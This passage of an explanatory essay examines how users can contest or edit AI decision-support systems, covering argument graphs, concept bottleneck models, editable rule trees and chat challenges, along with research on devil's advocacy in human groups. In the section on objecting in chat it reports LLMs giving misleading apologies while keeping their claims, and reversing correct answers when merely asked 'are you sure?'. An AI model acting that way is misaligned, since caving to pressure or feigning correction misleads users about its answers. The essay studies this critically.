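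With Le's importance factor, a doctor who distrusts a test can reduce its weight but can't record why. In a graph, she can attack the test result with her reason. This then affects every diagnosis and treatment that depends on the test, and a colleague can attack her reason in turn. The proposal also suggests combining graphs from several experts or AI models, with each specialist contributing the part she knows best.

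The drawback is that the numbers no longer have a clear meaning. A weight of evidence comes from two likelihoods, which researchers can check against patient records. The proposal allows an argument's initial weight to represent its importance, the confidence that it is valid, or the severity of a symptom, and these can differ a lot. If a doctor is certain that a patient has a very mild fever, for example, it is unclear whether the fever's score should be high or low.

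Yin and colleagues set out seven principles for ranking hypotheses.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More or stronger evidence for a hypothesis never lowers its rank |
| Balance | Adding evidence for and against in equal measure changes nothing |
| Equivalence | Hypotheses with the same evidence and initial weight rank equally |
| Dominance | With equal evidence against, the hypothesis with more or stronger evidence for it ranks at least as high |
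| Robustness | Small changes to the evidence or weights don't cause large changes in the ranking |
| Explainability | People can see why one hypothesis ranks above another |
| Contestability | Users can challenge the evidence, the weights and the ranking |

They report that several existing rules satisfy the first four and argue that graphs are well suited to the last two. They say it is unclear whether any existing rule makes the rankings robust.

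Monotonicity can't hold for evidence that helps a rival more. Suppose that in the three-diagnosis example, A starts at 40%, B at 35% and C at 25%. Finding 1 raises A to 43% and B to 52%. It is evidence for A because it makes A more probable, but it should still move A from first place to second. The principle is reasonable only for evidence that bears on one hypothesis and not on its rivals.

Robustness is probably the more serious gap. In the paper's example, every argument has an initial weight of 0.5 and every link a weight of 1, and antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end up with a strength of 0.40. A tiny change to a relevant score could put either treatment first. If the scores come from an LLM that gives slightly different numbers each time, the top treatment could change between two runs on the same patient. Showing the strengths beside the ranks would at least let the doctor see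 that the two treatments are almost equal.

The proposal also assumes that the graph is correct to begin with, although it describes building one reliably as a "core bottleneck". It acknowledges that users may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. Restricting who can edit the graph, or giving more weight to trusted contributors, would only partly protect against this.

### Where the objection attaches

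*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design. An LLM writes the arguments, and a separate program calculates which conclusions to accept. Each argument points to the passage of text it came from, so users can check for invented evidence. When a user adds an argument or changes a score, the program updates the whole graph.

In their example, a system recommends drug X for two reasons: the patient's symptoms match a certain condition, and X treats that condition effectively. A physician attacks the second reason by adding that the patient has a contraindication, a medical reason not to take the drug. The researchers expect this could reverse the recommendation.

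Whether it does depends partly on what the contraindication attacks and how strong it is. Suppose the recommendation has a base score of 0.5, each reason has a strength of 0.8, and the system uses DF-QuAD. The recommendation starts at 0.98. If the contraindication has the maximum strength of 1 and attacks the second reason, it reduces that reason to zero, but the recommendation falls only to 0.90. The symptoms still count as a reason to prescribe X, even though they are relevant only if X is a suitable treatment. If the physician instead uses the contraindication to attack the recommendation directly, the recommendation falls to 0.48, just under the threshold. A direct attack with a strength of 0.9 would leave it above the threshold, at 0.53.

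These scores are invented, and the proposal does not depend on DF-QuAD, but the example shows that a correct objection can fail even when the graph follows its rules. DF-QuAD treats the two reasons as separate supports, although the case for the drug needs both to be true. A physician is unlikely to know this, or that it matters which box she attaches her objection to. A safer design would let a contraindication veto the drug however many arguments support it.

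The choice of rule can also decide whether an objection succeeds. *ArgLLM-App* offers three rules, including quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers before adjusting the base score. When the radiologist adds the negative blood test, DF-QuAD leaves the diagnosis at 0.55, while quadratic energy puts it at 0.495. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the diagnosis under DF-QuAD but reject it under quadratic energy. The graph doesn't show which result is right, so researchers would have to compare the rules on cases with known answers. A rule that works well for one kind of decision may not work for another.

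### Corrections that apply to every case

Most of these systems build a new graph for each case, so a correction is lost when the case is closed. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that keeps corrections. It advises on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An LLM reads four clinical guidelines and builds a general graph for each treatment. Each argument in the graph has a condition, such as the patient being too frail for surgery. For each new patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and calculates the strength of the rest. A change to an argument in the general graph therefore affects every later patient to whom that argument applies.

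The researchers tested this on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. For one patient, the system ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the scores in the radiotherapy graph. They also clarified the descriptions of two patient characteristics so that the LLM would treat surgery as unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. Across all patients, the share of treatment scores that matched the right label rose from 80% to 88%.

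This is direct evidence that contesting a graph can improve its answers, not just change them. But it is weak evidence about what users would achieve, because the researchers knew the right answers when they made the changes. They also chose a version of the system with only moderate accuracy, which left room for improvement. Before any corrections, the same LLM had scored almost 88% when it read the guidelines and rated each treatment directly, though this took much more computing.

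The scoring was also generous. A score from 0.5 to 1 matched the label "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment a score of 0.5 would match every label. For the patient the researchers examined, their edits moved the score for the high dose of radiotherapy to just below 0.5, which was enough to count as correct. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments, which doesn't use these cut-offs, rose from 0.965 to 0.978 out of 1.

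One correction helped many patients partly because the patients were so alike. The 360 cases cover every combination of four ages, three tumour-marker results, five levels of physical ability, three tumour locations and two sexes, so a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus. Real patients vary more, and a change that is right for one may be wrong for another who meets the same condition. A mistaken correction would also affect every patient who meets that condition. A hospital would therefore need to test each change on past cases before adopting it, which is easier with a shared graph than with an LLM's private reasoning.

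ArgEval's results also depend heavily on choices that a user never sees. Across the 16 versions tested, the share of matching scores ranged from 44% to 88%. Letting the LLM set each treatment's own base score reduced the average from 81% to 66% (calculated from the paper's results), whereas the same choice had increased accuracy for Freedman and colleagues. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment may deserve a high score in general but still be wrong for a particular patient.

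### What is known about users

None of these papers on argument graphs reports an experiment that measured how well people decided after contesting a graph. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, and the ArgEval paper leaves user studies to future work. Leofante and colleagues cite a study by Yurrita and others, which found that being able to contest a decision can affect how fair people think an AI system is. Perceived fairness matters to a loan applicant, but a system can seem fairer without becoming more accurate. Vasileiou and colleagues list unanswered questions, including whether checking and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people and the AI make fewer mistakes together, and how easily people can find and fix the AI's errors.

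An experiment could measure the effect of objections by counting how often users change a wrong answer to a right one and how often they do the reverse. As in the break-even test from the first section, the result depends on how often the graph is right before users object. If it is right 80% of the time, and users correct 30% of its wrong answers but spoil 10% of its right ones, accuracy falls to 78%, even though users are three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

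## Editing the model's evidence, and whether the model improves

In most argument graphs, lowering a score changes the answer for one patient, while editing ArgEval's general graph also changes the answers for later patients. Many other systems let users edit evidence, but the effect of an edit is often less obvious. It can change the answer in the current case, how the model treats later cases, or only the explanation on the screen.

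### Telling the three effects apart

Suppose a simple model estimates the log odds of echinococcosis from three findings, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log odds = −1.5 + 2.5 × small cysts + 0.5 × keeps sheep − 1 × fever

The patient with the liver scan keeps sheep and has a fever, and the model detects small cysts, so the log odds are +0.5 and the probability is 62%. The radiologist thinks the small cysts are a scanner artefact. The table shows three edits she could make and what happens to a later patient who keeps sheep, has no fever and really has small cysts.

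| Edit | This patient | Later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 82% |
| She marks the small cysts as absent on this scan | 12% | 82% |
| She cuts the weight of small cysts from 2.5 to 0.8 | 23% | 45% |
| She deletes the small cysts from the written explanation | 62% | 82% |

The deletion has no effect because the software generates the explanation separately from the calculation. This can happen when an LLM explains another model's diagnosis.

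To find out what her edit did, she can rerun the edited case and another case with the same finding. If only the edited case changes, she has corrected one patient's record. If both change, she has altered the model. If neither changes, the edit may have had no effect or one too small to change the answer, so she should compare the probabilities as well as the answers.

An LLM may also change its answer just because the user objected. The user can check for this by making an irrelevant edit and seeing whether the answer changes.

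### Correcting concepts

A user can easily correct a concept bottleneck model on a single case. One part of the model, *g*, predicts the values of named concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, from an image *x*. Another part, *f*, predicts the answer from those values alone. If the user changes the values from *c* = *g*(*x*) to *c*′, the model returns *f*(*c*′) instead of *f*(*c*). Neither *g* nor *f* changes, so the model may make the same mistake on the next image.

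Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 and found that replacing wrong concept values with the true ones made the models' answers more accurate. But Furby, Cunnington and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that software made those corrections, so the result did not show what people could achieve.

*Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 paper on testing these models, defines the benefit of correction as the share of right answers afterwards minus the share before. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an automated test of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Corrections fixed 41.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.7% of the right ones. Since the model was right 81.7% of the time at first, the gain was

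(18.3% × 41.1%) − (81.7% × 2.7%) = 5.3 percentage points

The researchers also shuffled the concept labels so that the corrections went to the wrong concepts. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 81.1%, so the improvement came from correcting the right concepts and not just from changing some values.

Automated tests can still overstate what people could do. In CUB, a popular set of bird photographs, the concept labels describe the species and not the individual picture, so a bird photographed from behind may have the label "striped breast". A test that fills in such labels gives the model information about the species that a person looking at the photograph would not have. People also have limited time, which is why *Measuring What Matters* (2026) caps the number of concepts a user can correct in each case.

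### When people make the corrections

Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, using sliders to edit the model's concepts if they wished. Seven of them made 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The edits often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model's advice. Edits helped only a version of the model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

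One explanation is that the model weighs the concepts differently from a doctor, so a correction that seems important to her may barely affect its answer. If two mistakes had cancelled out, correcting only one can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. But many edits were probably not corrections. The researchers classed 45 of the 93 skin edits and 160 of the 243 Blackjack edits as adjustments by people who were unsure or exploring. When a doctor moves a slider just to see what happens, the resulting answer is a poor measure of how well she corrects the model.

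*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, made up of two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using visible features such as a white throat. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

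| Support | Emails: right answers | Birds: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing to the benefit of seeing them. For emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. Over-reliance therefore fell from 45% to 32%. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so seeing the concepts seems to have reduced accuracy on those emails very little, if at all.

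Bogani and colleagues are more positive about editing than the table suggests. In the bird experiment, 30 of the 86 people who could edit never did so. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% of those who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But this removes the least engaged people from only one group. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, so engagement is unlikely to explain the whole result. This only partly reassures me, because being careful may help more when the concepts are visible in a photograph than when they are a matter of opinion.

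People were more likely to edit the concepts that the model had wrong. They changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. But as in the break-even test, whether good edits outnumber bad ones depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, they do only if the model is wrong about more than 13% of the bird concepts or 29% of the email concepts. These thresholds are calculated from the reported rates and assume that every edit to a wrong concept corrects it. For comparison, the skin model in Furby's study was wrong about 9% of its concepts in testing.

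### Removing a word from every later email

EluciDebug, an early system for sorting emails by topic, let users change the model itself. It highlighted the words behind each classification. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), users could add words to this explanation or remove words from it.

The system used a naive Bayes classifier. With two topics, this classifier adds each word's weight of evidence to the log odds. If "match" is four times as likely in emails about sport as in emails about work, it adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the log odds of sport. A user who often gets work emails about matching invoices might remove the word. Removing it is like setting its importance factor to 0, except that the change applies to every later email, including those about football.

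*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) reports that EluciDebug helped users understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Email is a favourable case for editing because the user largely decides the right answer, whereas a radiologist can't decide which disease her patient has.

A more drastic method is to retrain the model. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) describes a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which people identified words that a text classifier should not have relied on. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Retraining can shift weight onto other words that often appear with the deleted ones, so the user can't predict the new model's behaviour from her edit alone.

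### Editable XAI

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, went further and let people rewrite the model's rules. In their system, CoExplain, a neural network makes the predictions and a decision tree explains them. The tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a house is more than 40 years old. The user and the AI can both edit it:

- To produce the first explanation, the software trains a tree to imitate the network. In the study, the trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of predictions.
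- When the user adds, deletes or changes a test, the software converts her tree into a new network with the same logic.
- If she asks for help, the software retrains that network on data and shows a revised tree next to hers. She can accept all of it, part of it or none.

The conversion turns each test into two artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no, with outputs between 0 and 1. The network calculates the value of a path that depends on two tests with outputs *p* and *q* as max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, the result is 0.7, and if either is 0, the result is 0. When several paths lead to the same answer, the network adds their values, up to a maximum of 1. Because the user's rules become the network, her edits affect every later prediction.

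Left alone, retraining could simply overwrite her rules. The software therefore minimises

error on the data + λ₁ × difference from her tree's predictions + λ₂ × difference from her tree's structure

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. She can also lock a threshold, such as age 40, or let the AI change only the thresholds, not the order of the tests.

The study involved 43 people aged 19 to 30 from one university. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. All of them worked on three prediction tasks, covering incomes, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers split the data into two sets with different patterns. They trained the AI on one set and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other, so that their background knowledge would conflict with the patterns the AI had learned.

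| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits needed to turn the final tree into the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| AI's answers guessed correctly, without seeing the tree | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| AI's answers guessed correctly, with the tree | 71% | 90% | 91% |
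| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The two rows on guessing are averages of the results for the three tasks. Chen and colleagues use them to measure understanding, and measure alignment by how close the predictions and structure are to the guideline. The type of system had no significant overall effect on guideline accuracy, although the differences look large, and the effect varied between tasks.

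Whether editing improved the model depends on whether its future cases resemble the original data or the guideline data. Models edited with CoExplain lost 9 points on the original data and gained 26 points on the guideline data. Averaged over the tasks, the edited model is better if more than about 26% of future cases resemble the guideline data. For editing by hand, that threshold is 47%. These thresholds are calculated from the table, and the real ones would differ by task.

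The results on understanding are harder to interpret because the groups predicted different models. People who edited predicted a model based on rules they had chosen, and one said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group predicted a model that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned. Editing may have made the AI easier to predict by making it more like its users, without teaching them much about the original AI. The study also didn't test whether people made better decisions, because they guessed the AI's answers rather than the correct ones.

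The comparison between groups also has a weakness. The paper reports random assignment, but the 14 people who edited by hand appear to be the same 14 whose comments had guided CoExplain's design.

Over-reliance can return when the AI starts suggesting edits. Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's changes. One participant concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see" after the AI repeatedly rejected the age of a house as a factor.

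### Correcting an AI's account of your goals

Users have a stronger claim to be right when the AI's inferences are about them. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) built Tempo, which infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use. It groups what appears on the screen into actions, actions into broader activities, and activities into goals. A user can rewrite a goal, merge two goals, move an activity from one goal to another, or remove evidence. Tempo flags these edits and prevents later inferences from overwriting them.

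For example, Tempo took the first author's messages about research paperwork as evidence that the author wanted to build a professional community. After the author removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to a research activity and merged two goals into one.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then edited its inferences in a single session. When the display showed the chain from actions to goals, 93% thought it was transparent enough, compared with 43% when it showed only screenshots as evidence for the goals. The two displays also contained different goals, so the chain may not explain the whole difference.

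The study did not test whether edits made later inferences more accurate. Even in this favourable case, users were not always reliable judges. Some accepted flattering goals without checking the evidence, and one participant who disagreed with a goal said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself". Since Tempo protects edits from later evidence, a goal that a user entered when feeling hopeful could remain long after it stopped matching her behaviour.

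### Editing an LLM's written reasoning

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets users edit an LLM's step-by-step reasoning, displaying each step as a box in a graph. A user can flag a step as wrong, delete it along with everything that follows from it, or add a step of her own. After she adds a step, the software sends the LLM the remaining steps and the new one, and prompts it to continue from there.

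In the paper's example, the LLM has to count the legs on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens. It correctly reaches 98, then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes the last two steps, leaving 98 as the answer.

The paper used an old model, Llama-2, and reports 91.7% accuracy on school maths problems with editing, compared with 74.8% when users could only accept the LLM's answer or ask for a new one. This is weak evidence that editing improved the LLM's reasoning. The 24 participants had backgrounds in computer science or related fields and could probably have solved many of the problems themselves, and the study had no group working without AI for comparison. The paper also has faulty references, including one that cites research on audio and video for a claim about language models.

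Editing the steps helps only if the steps influence the answer, and Pather and colleagues acknowledge that they may not. A user can test this by introducing a mistake and letting the LLM continue. If the user changes 9 cows to 10, an LLM that relies on the written steps should answer 102. If it still answers 98, it has either ignored the step or corrected it without showing the correction. An answer of 102 would show that the edited text can affect the result, but not that the original text contained all the reasons for the original answer.

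Concept bottleneck models don't have this problem at the final stage, because the answer depends only on the concept values. How the model computed those values may still be unclear.

### Objecting in chat

Most people who disagree with an LLM just tell it so. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLMs for facts, explanations and advice, then challenged the answers to see how the LLMs responded. They used six kinds of challenge: the answer was false, it had no basis, the LLM's reasoning was poor, the answer contradicted established knowledge, the LLM had no right to give advice, or its advice could do harm.

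Across 32,340 replies, the LLMs kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. About a third of the replies contained an apology, but in 59% of those the LLMs kept their claim unchanged. A user who reads such an apology may think she has corrected the answer when she hasn't.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Many replies to requests for advice also referred the user to outside experts. In health, 57% did, often by recommending a doctor, which is not much help if the user is a radiologist.

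On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were right and the challenges offered no new evidence, so keeping the claim was usually correct. A model that never changed its answers would do well on those questions, so the study can't show whether the same LLMs would change theirs in response to a good objection. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which LLMs reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

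Editing a concept or a rule has a more predictable effect than chatting with the model. The user can see which value she changed, and the effect doesn't depend on her tone. But the model may have no way to represent her reason, which she could always describe in chat. A good compromise might be to let her object in words, then show her which value the software proposes to change before she confirms it.

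### A confident user's wrong edit

The radiologist who cut the weight of small cysts from 2.5 to 0.8 was right that the cysts on this scan were an artefact, and the lower weight gave the right answer for her patient. But she corrected a mistake about one scan by changing how the model weighs small cysts in every patient. With the new weight, the highest possible probability of echinococcosis is 45%, for patients who have small cysts, keep sheep and have no fever. If the model proposes a diagnosis only above 50%, it will never propose echinococcosis again.

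She may remember several other false alarms, and her edit would fix them all. Suppose the hospital instead tests the edit on 200 past patients, 20 of whom had the disease. The figures are invented.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model identifies | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Patients without it whom the model clears | 168 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
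| Right answers | 184 (92%) | 180 (90%) |

The model now misses every case of the disease, but its overall accuracy falls by only two points. The hospital should therefore count, for each diagnosis, how many answers the edit corrected and how many it made wrong, using cases other than the ones that prompted the edit.

An even simpler safeguard is to apply each edit only to the current case unless the user asks to apply it more widely. Marking the cysts as absent would have solved the radiologist's problem without affecting anyone else. If she still wanted to change the weight, a colleague could review the test results first.

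CoExplain includes some useful protections. It compares the accuracy of the user's rules with that of the AI's version, lets her try her rules on test data, and lists the AI's edits. But the locks and similarity sliders can preserve bad rules as well as good ones, and showing people how accurate their rules are may not be enough. In the study that guided CoExplain's design, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that matched their own logic, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident users remain a problem.

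Past cases can also be misleading. If the hospital has just bought a scanner that often produces false cysts, testing on records from the old scanner will make a sensible edit look harmful. In the CoExplain study, the edits lowered accuracy on the AI's original data but raised it on the guideline data, so they would have looked harmful if the researchers had tested them only on the original data. When conditions have changed, the hospital could run the original and edited versions of the AI side by side on new patients before choosing between them. It should also record who made each edit and why, so that someone can reverse it if the reason no longer applies.

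## What a devil's advocate is, and what human groups show

A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against a particular position, usually a proposal that a group or its leader favours. The advocate doesn't have to believe the objections or offer an alternative. A colleague who reviews a doctor's edit could take this role. She may catch a mistake in the edit, but only if she looks for reasons against it.

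The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Church abolished the traditional role in 1983. It later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. Hitchens believed what he said, so he was an authentic dissenter.

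Several other practices resemble devil's advocacy. Suppose a hospital committee of four is about to buy a new scanner.

- **Devil's advocacy:** the chair asks one member to find everything wrong with the purchase.
- **Authentic dissent:** one member thinks the purchase is a mistake and says so.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** two members make the case for the scanner, and the other two draw up a rival plan, such as repairing the old scanner and hiring another radiologist. The committee then debates both plans and the assumptions behind them.
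- **Red-teaming:** a separate team tries to defeat the plan, for instance by hunting for ways the scanner could fail. Nemeth describes it as a pumped-up version of devil's advocacy.
- **Debate before a judge:** one speaker argues for the scanner and another against it, and the hospital's director, who has taken no side, decides.

A debater only has to persuade the director. A devil's advocate has to persuade the people who made the plan, which is probably harder.

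### The argument for assigning a critic

Supporters of devil's advocacy argue that groups settle on an answer too early, that objections bring out information members would otherwise keep to themselves, and that an assigned critic escapes the social penalty for dissent. Each claim has some support but is open to objections.

Psychologists often use hidden profiles to study early agreement. In a hidden profile, each member's information favours a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good points and six bad ones.

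The researchers told every member all three of C's bad points and one of the seven good ones, then gave each member two of the remaining six, so each knew three good and three bad points about C. For each rival, every member knew all four good points but only two of the six bad ones, so the rivals looked better. The table shows how the groups did, grouped by what their members preferred before the discussion.

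| Group | Chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagree, but nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that agreed at the start nearly always failed, although they had no strict time limit. The members of one group named their favourite, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

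But researchers design hidden profiles so that the information everyone shares favours the wrong option. In many real decisions, shared information and information that only one person has favour the same option, and early agreement just saves time. Evidence for groupthink, the theory that some groups put agreement ahead of judgement, is mixed. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of that research, lists a 1979 study by Tetlock of public statements by leaders involved in US foreign policy decisions. In the supposed groupthink cases, the leaders spoke in more simplistic terms and were more positive about their own side, but they were not more negative about their opponents, although the theory predicted they would be.

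The pilot experiment also supports the claim that objections bring out information. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes, compared with 54% and 15 minutes in groups that agreed. Disagreement seems to have helped even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). This is encouraging for devil's advocates, whose objections will often be wrong. Having a member who preferred the right candidate, C, helped more, but few people preferred C on the misleading information, and those who did may have been unusually good judges.

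Members of these groups really disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show that assigned objections would work as well. Real disagreement has not always helped. In the 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus that introduced this method, groups with two factions found the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups without factions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say that experiment's attempt to create factions did not work very well.

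In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) told each member of a three-person group to argue for one of three options, whatever she preferred, and rotated the roles during the discussion. Without rotation, a member defending option B would never have mentioned anything bad she knew about it. Groups with these roles brought up more information than groups that talked freely, including more of what only one member knew. Over four tasks they brought up more and more of this private information, but their decisions did not improve significantly, so mentioning a fact evidently does not ensure that the group uses it.

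The roles in that experiment were closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy. Most earlier experiments on either technique could not have tested the claim, because every group member received the same information. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that any benefit in those experiments may have come from individuals making better use of what they already knew.

The most intuitive reason to assign the role is to protect dissenters from social disapproval. If the chair has told a committee member to object, her colleagues have less reason to resent her. According to Nemeth, organisations like the technique because they want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. But *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that playing devil's advocate can still threaten a person's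 acceptance by the group.

The protection also has a drawback, because the mere fact that a devil's advocate objects is not evidence against a plan. Suppose that one plan in four is bad, and that a colleague speaks up against 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Her dissent has a weight of evidence of ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 and raises the probability that the plan is bad from 25% to 50%, before anyone has considered her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the fact that she objects has a weight of ln(1/1) = 0. Only the content of her objections can change the probability. If she tries hard and finds nothing serious, that is mild evidence for the plan.

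### Effects on decision quality

In many experiments on decision quality, groups plan a strategy for a company. In the best-known one, published in 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways of working on a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members proposed a plan and the others attacked it. The dialectical inquiry groups developed two opposing plans and debated them, while the consensus groups looked for a decision that everyone could accept. Judges rated the plans and the assumptions behind them higher in the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups than in the consensus groups.

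Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups, which talked until everyone agreed, did not.

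*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed middle managers who used the same three methods repeatedly. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Practice made decisions better and faster, whereas in Greitemeyer's experiment only the discussion improved.

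A 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk statistically combined the results of separate experiments. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it as support for the view that both techniques raise the quality of group decisions. Much of this research compared the techniques with the "expert approach" rather than with consensus. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this approach as basing strategic decisions on analyses and proposals by staff experts, so it closely resembles recommendation-driven support. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also conclude from past research that both techniques improve on the expert approach.

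The evidence is less clear on which technique is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most experiments used students and the case studies involved practising managers, so both results could be right. But a case study usually can't show what the same managers would have decided without the technique.

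The 1986 study's evidence on quality depends on judges' opinions, because strategic plans rarely have a right answer, and judges may prefer plans that discuss more objections. Chanin and Simko (1991) make a similar complaint in *The Boundaries Extended*, and they replaced the business case with a computer game that measured how much each group invested in factories and research. Dialectical inquiry groups invested significantly more than devil's advocacy, consensus and control groups. However, investing more is not always wise, and the experiment with managers had only two groups per method.

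The other problem is that devil's advocacy, besides raising objections, makes the group write down a proposal, examine it and think again. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that this structure, rather than the dissent, may explain some of the benefit. A fair test would give the comparison group an equally structured second look with no one assigned to object.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the harm an advocate can do, because most members in the hidden-profile experiments started out wrong, and the strategy experiments usually had no right answer to abandon. Applying the break-even test to a group would require knowing how often an advocate talks the group out of good decisions as well as bad ones.

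### Effects on thinking and the number of ideas

Nemeth's experiments compared assigned objections with authentic ones that used the same words. In the first, which she began in 1998, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight ranges between $1 and more than $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The participants didn't know that the messages they received were scripted. Each person read that two others agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the fourth member also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

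Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position, so the advocate seems to have made people better at arguing for what they already believed.

One explanation is that participants ignored the advocate because they didn't know what she really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three kinds of advocate. The group knew that the first agreed with the position she had to argue and that the second disagreed with it, but didn't know the third's view. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions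 than those who had faced any of the advocates, and results did not differ among the three kinds of advocate.

The advocate who believed her own argument was less effective than the authentic dissenter, even though she held the same view and used the same script, and the group knew what she believed. This suggests that dissent doesn't work only by revealing that a colleague disagrees. Nemeth thinks that assigning the role hides the dissenter's courage and conviction, and that people engage less with someone they can't persuade to change her mind. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

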